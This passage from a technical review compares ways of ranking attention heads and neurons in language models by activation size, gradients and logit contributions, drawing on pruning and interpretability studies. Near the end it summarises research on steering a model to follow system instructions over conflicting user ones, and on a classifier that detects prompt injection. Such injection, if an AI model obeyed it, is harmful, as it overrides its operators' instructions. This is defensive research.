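The eight wins on MMLU are also less independent than they look, because four come from a single OLMo-2 model at different stages of fine-tuning and two come from versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the distribution of head scores.

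First-token attention did worst on the OLMo-2 models, which often use a second sink further into the text. This measure is also sensitive to the kind of prompt. Selecting 15 per cent of heads in one OLMo-2 model required a cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, compared with 0.457 and 0.435 for the layer-normalised average norm. Prompt length probably explains some of this sensitivity, because a longer text gives each token more places to attend to. The MMLU prompts, which included five worked examples, were about 3,000 tokens long.

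Measuring before or after W_O made little difference overall. In three models tested both ways on MMLU, the researchers could zero 8.6 per cent of heads using the layer-normalised average norm measured before W_O, and 8.3 per cent using the same norm measured after it. Measuring after W_O was worse for two models and better for the third, Qwen2.5-7B, where the share rose from 7.5 to 9.0 per cent.

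These results support using output size to find idle heads, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared it only with random choice and other scores from the forward pass, not with activation times gradient or any other attribution score. They also removed at most about 30 per cent of heads, always from the bottom of the ranking, and zeroing a small output is a small change. The experiment therefore does not show whether the heads with the largest outputs are the most important.

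### Keeping the heads with the largest outputs

Work on faster inference provides some evidence about the top of the ranking. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran three of Meta's OPT models, with 30 to 175 billion parameters, twice on each input. In the first run they recorded which heads and neurons had large outputs, and in the second they used only those. Performance stayed about the same with up to 80 per cent of the heads and 95 per cent of the neurons switched off for a given token. Different inputs needed different heads, so this doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the heads could be deleted.

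In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) kept the heads with the largest output norms in each layer, zeroed the rest and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping 30 per cent of heads raised perplexity by 5 per cent in OPT-66B but by 37.4 per cent in the smaller OPT-6.7B. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that larger models can work with a smaller share of their heads because they have more heads in total.

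So in a large model, the heads with the largest outputs seem to account for most of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The same evidence is weaker for a narrow behaviour such as verb agreement, which could depend on a few heads with small outputs that have little effect on average perplexity.

A drawback of using the norm to choose which heads to run is that a head's output has to be computed before it can be measured. Shrestha and colleagues instead train a small network in each layer to predict which heads will have the largest outputs, so that the model can skip the others.

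### Removing heads permanently

Pruning removes heads permanently, so it requires one ranking for all inputs. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, used output norms to shrink NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 into the smaller Minitron models. They ran the model on 1,024 text samples and combined each head's output norms into one score. They chose this method because computing gradients for a model of that size takes too much memory and compute.

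Muralidharan and colleagues found that how they combined the norms of each head's outputs made a large difference to the pruned model. The best method was to average over positions within each sample, then take the square root of the sum of squares across samples. Squaring gives extra weight to samples on which a head is unusually active. Suppose one head scores 1 on each of two samples and another scores 0 and 1.8. The first has the higher average (1 against 0.9), but the second has the higher root of summed squares (1.8 against about 1.4). Using squares over positions as well made the pruned model worse, even after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens.

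The Minitron models performed well, but they provide little evidence about the head ranking. The 8-billion-parameter version kept all 48 heads in each layer and lost only neurons and residual-stream dimensions. The 4-billion version kept 24 heads per layer, but it was retrained on 94 billion tokens, which could have made up for a poor choice of heads. Muralidharan and colleagues also report much better results than LLM-Pruner, a gradient-based method, but they compare complete procedures, including retraining. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) uses the same scoring method, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), about a compressed Polish language model, also draws on it.

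First-token attention has done better in permanent pruning than in the test by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attended most to the first token. At a pruning ratio of 25 per cent, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.1 per cent accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, down from 67.3 per cent for the full model. Wanda-SP, a method based on weights and activations, reached 57.2 per cent, and Mag-SP, based on weights alone, reached 40.3 per cent. However, Wanda-SP had a better (lower) perplexity than first-token attention, at 10.75 compared with 20.55.

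The two studies don't contradict each other, because Sok and colleagues did not compare their method with output norm. They also measured attention on MMLU questions without worked examples. Those prompts are much shorter than the ones Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used, and the shorter length may make first-token attention a better guide.

### Comparisons with gradient-based importance

Gradient-based head ranking goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). The paper considers multiplying each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and scores the head by how quickly the model's loss changes as that number changes. This rate is the head's output times the gradient, which is the attribution score with a reference value of zero. Michel and colleagues averaged its absolute value over a set of texts and normalised the scores within each layer,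 much as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later did with norms. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could prune about 20 per cent of the heads in a translation model and 40 per cent in BERT, an early language model from Google, without noticeably reducing performance. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, but they did not try ranking by output norm.

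Later comparisons often leave out output size too. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) tests a new head score against attention entropy, the size of each head's weights, Michel and colleagues' score and random choice, among others. *Greedy-Gnorm* compares a gradient score only with attention entropy and random choice.

Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *ShadowLLM*, ranking heads and neurons in OPT models by output norm and by activation times gradient. They trained small networks to predict each score from the input, then switched off the components with the lowest predicted scores. With half of OPT-13B switched off, average accuracy on seven tasks was 61.2 per cent using the gradient score and 59.3 per cent using the norm.

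That gap is hard to interpret because the two prediction networks had different designs and the benchmark may not measure pruning damage well. The full model scored only 58.3 per cent, less than either pruned version. In a test on OPT-1.3B without any prediction networks, Akhauri and colleagues averaged each score over 2,720 examples and permanently removed the lowest-ranked components. Activation times gradient and a squared version of that product preserved perplexity better than the other criteria. But all these tests removed heads and neurons together, so the gradient's advantage could come mostly from the neurons.

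*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports a small test of the top-ranked heads, comparing size with direction instead of gradients. The test model sorted inputs into two classes, and the researchers removed the six heads that ranked highest for correctly identified positive cases. The model correctly identified 117 fewer positive cases when the heads were chosen by the size of their contribution, 161 fewer when they were chosen by how far they pushed the output towards the right class, and 257 fewer when they were chosen by a combination of the two. Overall performance fell only slightly, with the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, dropping by 0.007, 0.009 and 0.014 respectively. For negative cases, removing the heads chosen by direction alone lowered F1 by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for those chosen by the combined score.

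## Ranking neurons by how strongly they activate

Researchers mostly rank heads by output size to find ones they can remove. With neurons, they more often want to find the few that produce a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact. Finding those neurons depends on the top of the ranking, where size should be less reliable than at the bottom.

### Three versions of the score

Besides |m| and |m|·‖v‖, the length of a neuron's contribution, researchers also use standardised activation, which measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. If μ is the neuron's average activation over many texts and SD is its standard deviation, then:

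z = (m − μ) / SD

The score is |z|. Because it subtracts the neuron's usual activation, it is a kind of deviation score. The three scores can put the same neurons in three different orders:

| Neuron | m | μ | SD | ‖v‖ | \|m\| | \|m\|·‖v‖ | \|z\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |

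Neuron A has the largest activation, but weighting by ‖v‖ ranks B above it. C has the smallest activation and the smallest contribution, yet it ranks first by |z| because its activation is usually close to zero.

Unlike the other two scores, |m| depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated neuron like those in Llama, the activation is proportional to x·k, so halving k and doubling v would halve the activation but leave the neuron's contribution and the model's output unchanged. |m|·‖v‖ and |z| would also stay the same, as would activation times gradient, because the gradient with respect to m would double. So it only makes sense to compare neurons by |m| if their output vectors have similar lengths.

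The weighted form comes from Geva and colleagues, who define a neuron's share of its layer's output as:

share of neuron i = |mᵢ|·‖vᵢ‖ / Σⱼ |mⱼ|·‖vⱼ‖

The sum is the same for every neuron in the layer, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. The ranking uses absolute values because GPT-2's neurons can have negative activations, some of which are among the ten largest contributions in a layer. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, the top ten are 0.24 per cent of a layer's neurons but typically account for about 5 per cent of the sum.

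Geva and colleagues used the score to decide which neurons to study, not to test whether those neurons matter. They also measured how much each contribution directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's final prediction, in the layer where that token became the top candidate and stayed there. In GPT-2, the ten largest contributions changed the logit by −4.9 to 8.5, with a mean of 1.3, while ten random neurons changed it by −0.2 to 0.2. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the largest contributions changed it by −0.8 to 1.2, with a mean of almost exactly zero. Large contributions therefore had larger direct effects than random ones, but many of them lowered the prediction's logit.

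Some researchers count how often a neuron is active instead of measuring how strongly it activates. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) describes both approaches as widely used and compares them with its own method for ranking neurons in models that process images and text.

### Searching for groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues also compared activation size with gradient-based scores when searching for groups of neurons, which they call communities. They ran the search eight times on one million prompts, each time using a different score to pick the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The communities had 2 to 128 neurons.

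They tested the communities on 852,263 prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. A community explained a prompt if it passed three tests in the same set of layers:

- Zeroing the community changed the model's prediction substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Zeroing all the neurons in those layers also changed the prediction by at least 0.7, which confirmed that the layers mattered.
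- Zeroing all the neurons in those layers except the community changed the prediction by no more than 0.2.

The second and third tests kept the always-on neurons and used the same list for every score. The table gives the share of prompts that the first 10,000 communities explained, and a single layer was enough for a prompt to count as explained. The middle column shows which factors affect the order of neurons within a layer. In that column, θ is the angle between a neuron's output vector and the gradient.

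| Score | Factors that affect the order | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | \|m\|, ‖v‖, \|cos θ\| | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | \|z\|, ‖v‖, \|cos θ\| | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | ‖v‖, \|cos θ\| | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | – | 2.91% |
| Activation weighted by output length | \|m\|, ‖v‖ | 2.74% |
| Activation | \|m\| | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | \|z\| | 2.53% |

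The experiment isolates the effect of direction unusually well because, within a layer, the weighted activation and activation times gradient differ only in |cos θ|. Including |cos θ| raised coverage from 2.74 to 9.94 per cent. Size still helped, since multiplying the gradient by |m| raised coverage from 6.31 to 9.94 per cent.

The choice of metric for the gradient mattered much less. The table uses the log-probability of the model's top prediction. Shilov and colleagues also multiplied activation by the gradient for the token that actually came next in the text, which gave 8.88 per cent, and for the margin between the top two predictions, which gave 8.74 per cent. Weighting the activation score by output length added only 0.02 percentage points, or about 170 prompts.

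All three activation scores did slightly worse than the shuffled communities, but this does not mean that they were worse than chance, because the shuffled communities consisted entirely of neurons that the activation-times-gradient search had found. Shilov and colleagues took the communities from that search that had explained at least one prompt, then randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer. Every community kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. They also used the gradient-based top fives to choose which prompts to test the shuffled communities on.

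Some of these neurons may have a large enough effect for a community to pass the tests even when they are grouped with the wrong neurons. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, zeroing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37 when the other neurons in the community's layers were already zeroed. A shuffled community that happened to contain such a neuron could pass in that layer. Groups of neurons drawn at random from the whole model would be a fairer test of chance, and would probably explain far fewer prompts.

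Coverage is also an indirect measure of a ranking's quality, because a score could pick out important neurons on many prompts and still have low coverage if those neurons didn't form recurring groups. Even the best score left about 90 per cent of prompts unexplained, so the comparison mainly concerns behaviours that depend on a few neurons.

A more direct check used 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier research had linked to addition. The 40 neurons in that layer that scored highest on activation times gradient for addition prompts included 17 of the 28. Forty neurons drawn at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the 28. Shilov and colleagues report this check only for the gradient-based score, so it's unclear how many of the 28 have large activations.

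### Neurons that help recall a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that express individual facts. For each of 27,738 facts, they gave the model about nine phrasings of a sentence with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored every neuron on each phrasing by integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct answer as the metric, a reference value of zero and 20 points. For each phrasing, they kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then discarded those kept for too few of the phrasings. This left about four of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons per fact.

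As a baseline, Dai and colleagues applied the same procedure to the activation itself. They used the signed activation m rather than its absolute value |m|, but this makes little difference because activations of BERT's neurons cannot fall below about −0.17.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when the neurons are zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
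| Change when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Average activation on web texts that mention both parts of the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

Ranking neurons by activation performed much worse. Nearly half of the neurons it selected for one fact were also selected for a fact of a different kind, and they were almost as active on random texts as on texts about the fact. They seem to be strongly active on almost any input.

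The procedure probably made this worse. Dai and colleagues keep only neurons that recur across phrasings, to remove those that respond to grammar or to particular words. A neuron ranked by integrated gradients has to affect the answer in most phrasings to be kept, but one ranked by activation only has to be strongly active in most phrasings, which favours neurons that are always strongly active. Ranking by activation on a single prompt might have done somewhat better.

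Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by selecting neurons separately for each sentence. They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept only those where the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they ranked the MLP neurons by eight scores, zeroed the top ten and ran the model again.

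Their own score estimates how much a neuron raises the log-probability of the correct token w:

score = log p(w | x + mv) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output. Yu and Ananiadou calculate the probabilities by applying the model's final matrix directly to x and to x + mv, as if there were no later layers. The score can be computed without a gradient, but unlike |m|, it depends on the neuron's direction and the correct answer.

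Another of their scores uses only the output vector v. Applying the final matrix to v ranks the whole vocabulary, and the score is 1 divided by the correct token's rank. The table shows the correct token's average probability after zeroing the ten neurons, so lower is better.

| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 Large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| ‖v‖ | 7.1% | 21.3% |
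| \|m\| | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| \|m\|·‖v‖ | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| 1 / rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| \|m\| / rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Zeroing the neurons with the largest activations (|m|) or contributions (|m|·‖v‖) made the correct answer slightly more likely on average. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these neurons may support other tokens that compete with the answer. In Llama-7B, the average probability rose but the average log-probability fell slightly, from −2.24 to −2.35 for |m| and to −2.39 for |m|·‖v‖, so the effect varied between sentences.

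In GPT-2 Large, zeroing the ten neurons with the largest |m| raised the correct token's probability by about a fifth. In a separate test, zeroing 300 random units (100 MLP neurons and 200 similar units inside attention heads) changed it by only about 0.14 per cent. Ranking by |m| therefore picked out neurons that influence the output, but not the ones that support the correct answer.

As in the community search, size became useful when combined with direction. Multiplying 1/rank by |m| lowered the probability from 5.8 to 4.0 per cent in GPT-2 Large and from 18.1 to 13.0 per cent in Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their scores with a gradient-based one, so their results show that direction is useful but not whether a gradient would capture it better.

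### A test where activation came closer

*NEAT* reports a much better result for |m|. The paper looks for neurons in GPT-2 Large that represent a broad concept, hate speech, instead of a single fact. It averages the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences and feeds the average back into the model as an input. It then zeroes each neuron in turn and measures how much the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words change.

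The ranking was tested by zeroing the top ten neurons and measuring how well the model then predicted the last token of each of ten sentences. One measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct token is always the model's top prediction and 0.5 if it is always second. Lower values mean the neurons mattered more.

| Score used to choose the ten neurons | Mean reciprocal rank | Probability of the correct token |
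|---|---|---|
| *NEAT*'s concept score | 0.000065 | 0.000005 |
| Effect on log-probability in one sentence | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| \|m\| | 0.180 | 0.007 |
| \|m\|·‖v‖ | 0.95 | 0.396 |
| ‖v‖ | 1.0 | 0.987 |

In one sentence, |m| did better than the score based on log-probability when measured by probability, but worse when measured by mean reciprocal rank. It also did far better than |m|·‖v‖. Yu and Ananiadou had found little difference between |m| and |m|·‖v‖ in the same model, and neither had lowered the correct token's probability.

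The test may explain the difference. The model assigned the last token in these sentences a probability of 0.987 even after the researchers zeroed the ten neurons with the longest output vectors. A ranking could therefore do well by finding neurons whose removal damages the model in general, even if they have nothing to do with hate speech.

*NEAT*'s own neurons seem to have this effect. Without them, the correct token had an average probability of 0.000005, below the 0.00002 expected from a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The paper reports the hate-speech test only for hateful sentences, so the results don't show whether these neurons are specific to hate speech or needed for all text. The test also used only ten sentences, drawn from the 2,000 used to build the concept vector, so it is weak evidence that |m| can find neurons for a concept.

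*NEAT* also tests |m| divided by rank and gets exactly the same averages as for |m| alone. Its rank is the correct token's position in the model's overall prediction, which is the same for every neuron on a given sentence, so dividing by it cannot change the neurons' order. Yu and Ananiadou's rank improved their results because it depends on each neuron's output vector.

### Finding neurons the model can do without

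If neurons with large activations are important for text in general, ranking them by activation might work better when the goal is to preserve or damage overall performance. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) tested this on five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The paper uses "neuron" for one row of any weight matrix in an attention or MLP block, so most of its units are not neurons in the sense used here. Llama-3.2-3B has 774,144 such rows.

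Eswar and colleagues ranked all the rows in a model together by their mean absolute output on 128 short texts from Wikipedia. They compared this ranking with random order, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients. For each ranking they zeroed either the lowest or the highest rows and measured perplexity. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, whose perplexity was originally 13.3:

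| Ranking | Lowest 5% zeroed | Lowest 10% zeroed | Highest 5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 419 | 7,085 | 882 |
| Mean activation | 495 | 1,855 | 164,000 |
| LRP | 18.2 | 33.9 | 259,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.2 | 25.6 | 290,000 |

Mean activation was good at finding rows whose removal ruins the model. A uniform guess over Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so removing the highest-ranked 5 per cent of rows left the model useless under all three non-random rankings. But mean activation was poor at finding rows that the model can do without. It was no better than random order when 5 per cent of rows were removed, and at 10 per cent it was better than random but still far worse than either attribution method.

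This is the opposite of the pattern for heads, where a small output was a fairly good sign that a head was idle. One reason may be that Eswar and colleagues compared rows across layers and matrix types without adjusting for scale. Gradients vary much more across a whole model than within one layer, so a small output is a less reliable sign of a small effect. Many of the rows also don't write to the residual stream. For example, the model multiplies the output of a row in a query matrix by a number from a key, so a small output can still have a large effect if the key's number is large.

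Low mean activation did identify some unimportant rows in Gemma-3-12B. Zeroing the lowest 5 per cent left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, but performance collapsed when more than 10 per cent were zeroed.

The activation ranking was also very stable, which could give researchers false confidence in it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rankings from eight and 128 texts had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for LRP. Yet zeroing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent of rows gave a perplexity of 139,874 with mean activation and 830 with LRP. A row's typical output size can be measured consistently, but it indicates little about whether the model needs the row.

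### Direction, target and the number of neurons

In the searches for neurons behind particular facts and predictions, every score that clearly beat activation size used information about the target output. Shilov and colleagues used the gradient for the model's own prediction, Dai and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer, and Yu and Ananiadou used the correct token's logit. Each group then tested the neurons by their effect on the same kind of target. Ranking by activation size can do well on such a test only if the neurons that matter for the target also happen to have large activations.

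The target can be a neuron instead of a token, as in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), which looks for the earlier components that a given neuron depends on. It scores each component using both how much its activation varies and how closely its output vector aligns with the neuron's input weights. Ranking by variation alone was markedly less accurate than using the full score in every model tested. Alignment provided most of the useful information, although adding variation visibly improved the results for GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

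Better attribution methods may widen the gap between attribution and activation size. Arora and colleagues found that RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all their tests on subject–verb agreement. Neither the community search nor the factual-recall studies compared activation size with RelP.

The searches for particular behaviours also selected very few neurons:

| Study | What the researchers wanted to find | MLP neurons selected | Share of the neurons ranked |
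|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Groups behind common predictions | 5 per layer | 0.035% |
| Dai and colleagues | Neurons for one fact | About 4 | 0.011% |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Neurons that support a factual answer | 10 | 0.003–0.005% |
| *NEAT* | Neurons for hate speech | 10 | 0.005% |

Because these searches select so few neurons, a handful that activate strongly on most inputs can take up much of the list. Selecting more leaves room for neurons that activate less strongly but matter for the task. This may help explain why ranking by activation size worked well in the OPT experiments by Liu and colleagues, which kept 5 per cent of neurons for each token, more than a hundred times the share selected in any of these searches. Liu and colleagues also had an easier goal, since they only had to preserve the model's general behaviour, not identify which neurons produced a particular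 answer.

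## Measuring each component's share of the residual stream

A magnitude score measures a component's output by itself. But a contribution of length 2 can make up most of a short residual stream or very little of a long one, and other contributions may cancel it. Some methods therefore compare each contribution with the sum it is part of, which still takes only a forward pass. Others also use a target direction to show whether the contribution raises or lowers a particular token's logit.

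### Weighting attention by vector length

The idea began with the sums inside attention heads. A head's output at position i is a sum of vectors, one from each position j that it reads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring how much each token contributes by the length of its vector:

contribution of token j = Aᵢⱼ · ‖W_O uⱼ‖

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W_O uⱼ is the token's value vector after the output matrix. Suppose a head reads three tokens, one of which is a separator that marks the end of a paragraph:

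| Token | Attention weight | Length of W_O uⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "keys" | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |

Like the attention sinks described earlier, the separator gets the most attention but contributes little, less than half as much as "keys".

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weight and vector length in BERT across 992 Wikipedia passages. For separator tokens, the two had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they did not get less attention.

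A second experiment tested whether vector length is a better guide than attention weight to which words a head draws information from. In a German-to-English translation model, the researchers used each measure to match English words with the German word that contributed most. When they matched German words with the English word the model had just received as input, the error rate in the best layer was 25.0 per cent using vector length and 29.8 per cent using attention weight.

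The layer with the largest contributions was also the best one for this purpose. The researchers then used the same criterion to choose a layer for matching German words with the English word the model was about to write. That layer had an error rate of 83.0 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent in the best layer. Large contributions showed that the layer was active, but not which of the two tasks it was performing.

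### Measuring closeness to the total

Vector lengths make poor shares of a sum, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead score each vector by how close it is to the total. If y is the sum of the vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, then:

proximity(zⱼ) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁)

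share(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ)

The subscript 1 marks the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a transformer's vectors often have a few extremely large entries, which dominate the usual Euclidean length because it squares each entry. In a vector with one entry of 30 and 99 entries of 1, the large entry accounts for 90 per cent of the sum of squares but only 23 per cent of the L1 norm.

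Suppose three components add up to y = (4, 2), which has an L1 norm of 6:

| Component | Contribution | Usual length | L1 distance from y | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 5.1 | 2 | 4 | 57% |
| B | (−3, 0) | 3.0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| C | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 3 | 3 | 43% |

B has the second-largest contribution but gets no credit because it opposes the total. Yet removing B would change the total from (4, 2) to (7, 2), which could easily affect the model's answer.

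Proximity is closely related to activation times gradient. If no entry of z overshoots the matching entry of y, the proximity before negative values are set to zero is the dot product of z with the signs of y's entries. Those signs are the gradient of ‖y‖₁, so proximity is an attribution score for the L1 norm of the stream instead of a logit. It measures how much a component increases that norm, which may have little to do with the answer.

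Overshooting the total lowers a component's proximity. A's first entry is 5 and the total's is 4, so A's proximity is 4 instead of 6. A vector that points in the same direction as the total but is twice as long has a proximity of zero.

Shares also depend on how a researcher divides the sum. If A and B were a single block, its contribution would be (2, 1) and its share would be 50 per cent, less than A's share alone.

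### Tracing routes back from the output

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use these shares to extract a circuit from a single forward pass:

1. Start with the residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token.
2. Split it into the MLP block's output and the stream just before that block, and compute the share of each.
3. Split the stream before the MLP block into the stream that entered the layer and the vectors that each head brought from each position. Compute their shares too.
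4. Keep the terms whose share is above a threshold, such as 0.03.
5. Move back to the streams that the kept terms came from, and repeat until reaching the input.

A head is part of the circuit if at least one of its vectors is above the threshold. The method splits attention blocks into heads but leaves MLP blocks whole, so it doesn't rank neurons. Ferrando and Voita note that leaving MLP blocks whole also tends to give them larger shares than individual heads.

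On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, but they also included several heads that appeared on nearly every prompt. These extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on contrasting prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses the method to compare how models process different languages, likewise notes that the method tends to find generic components and larger circuits than patching does.

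Some heads account for a large share of the residual stream only on particular kinds of text. In Llama 2-7B, the heads with the largest shares on addition problems were among those with the smallest shares on ordinary web text, so a ranking averaged over general text would have put them near the bottom.

Ferrando and Voita processed 50 prompts in 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. The speed advantage over attribution patching, which also needs only a few passes, would be much smaller.

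Like a magnitude score, the procedure never uses an output token, so the routes are the same whichever tokens a researcher wants to compare.

### Adding a target direction

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much a contribution adds to a chosen token's logit. The model computes that logit as the dot product of the final stream with a fixed vector r, the token's row in the final matrix. If the final normalisation step is ignored, each contribution c adds its own part:

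direct logit attribution = r · c

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) applies this to heads, MLP blocks and single neurons. For a neuron, c is mv, so the score is m(r · v). To compare two tokens, a researcher replaces r with the difference between their vectors.

In the example above, if one token has r = (1, 0) and another has r = (0, 1), then A, B and C add 5, −3 and 2 to the first token's logit and 1, 0 and 1 to the second's. B strongly lowers the first logit even though its share is zero. A and C raise the second logit equally, although A is more than twice as long as C.

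DLA is activation times gradient, computed without the layers after the component. It therefore needs no backward pass, but it misses anything later layers do with the component's output.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used DLA to rank neurons in Qwen2.5-3B on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Their target was the vector for "Yes" minus the vector for "No". A neuron in layer 30 strongly favoured "Yes" and one in layer 31 strongly favoured "No". The main inputs to these neurons came from two heads in layer 24, which activation patching had already identified as important.

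### Comparing DLA with the full gradient

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested whether leaving out the later layers worsens the choice of heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a system message asking for an answer in English and a user message asking for French. The model was supposed to follow the system message but rarely did.

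For each head, the researchers split the DLA of the first output token by where the head had read from. They selected heads that drew more support for that token from the user's instruction than from the system's. In those heads, they multiplied the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. They then repeated the experiment with other ways of choosing heads, including activation times the full gradient. The figures for following the system message are averages over four kinds of prompt:

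| Heads changed | System message followed | Repetitive, broken outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Chosen by DLA | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by activation times gradient | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those DLA did not choose | 9.8% | 0.38% |

The gradient did slightly better than DLA on three kinds of prompt and slightly worse on the fourth, with no gap larger than one percentage point. Both clearly beat random choice, and the heads excluded by DLA had almost no effect.

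However, this test can't reveal small differences between rankings. Changing every head worked just as well for following the system message, so a selection could include many unnecessary heads without lowering the score. Groups of four heads in this model also share value vectors, and Zeng and colleagues changed a group's shared vectors if any of its heads qualified, so two different selections could lead to the same changes. The researchers did not try choosing heads by output size, so the results don't show how much the target direction helped.

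### Multiplying share by direction

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, combine the two approaches. They study a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their score for a head with output h is:

influence = (w · h) × (head's share of its layer) × (layer's weight)

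The vector w points from the "harmless" class towards the "injection" class, so w · h is a form of DLA. The shares use the proximity formula, and a layer's weight is its share divided by the sum of all layers' shares.

Size enters this product more than once, because w · h already grows with the length of h. In the three-component example, A and C both add 1 to the second token's logit, but multiplying by their shares gives them scores of 0.57 and 0.43. B's score for the first token is zero, even though B lowers that token's logit by 3. The influence score can therefore miss a head whose output opposes the rest of its layer, no matter how strongly that head affects the decision.

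A large share would show that a head is active, but the sign of its score also shows which class it pushes towards. Bouger and colleagues divided prompts into four groups by true class and by whether the classifier was right. One head in the last layer had the highest average score towards "injection" in all four groups. Among prompts that the model labelled harmless, the same head also had the strongest average score towards "harmless" when its score was negative.

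In the ablation test described earlier, Bouger and colleagues measured the size of a head's contribution by its proximity share, not its output length. They report no control with random heads, so it is hard to judge how much ranking heads by size, direction or both improves on chance.

### Finding heads that retrieve information

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applies DLA to heads that find facts in long texts. Researchers usually identify these heads by checking whether they attend to the word that the model then copies. This method fails when the answer is not the word the head attends to. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about where Yuki lives and write a vector that favours the answer "Yuki".

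Gema and colleagues measure what a head writes from each position j:

φⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (r · W_O uⱼ)

This is Kobayashi and colleagues' formula, but it uses the dot product with the answer's direction instead of vector length. In an illustration from the paper, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another has a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit.

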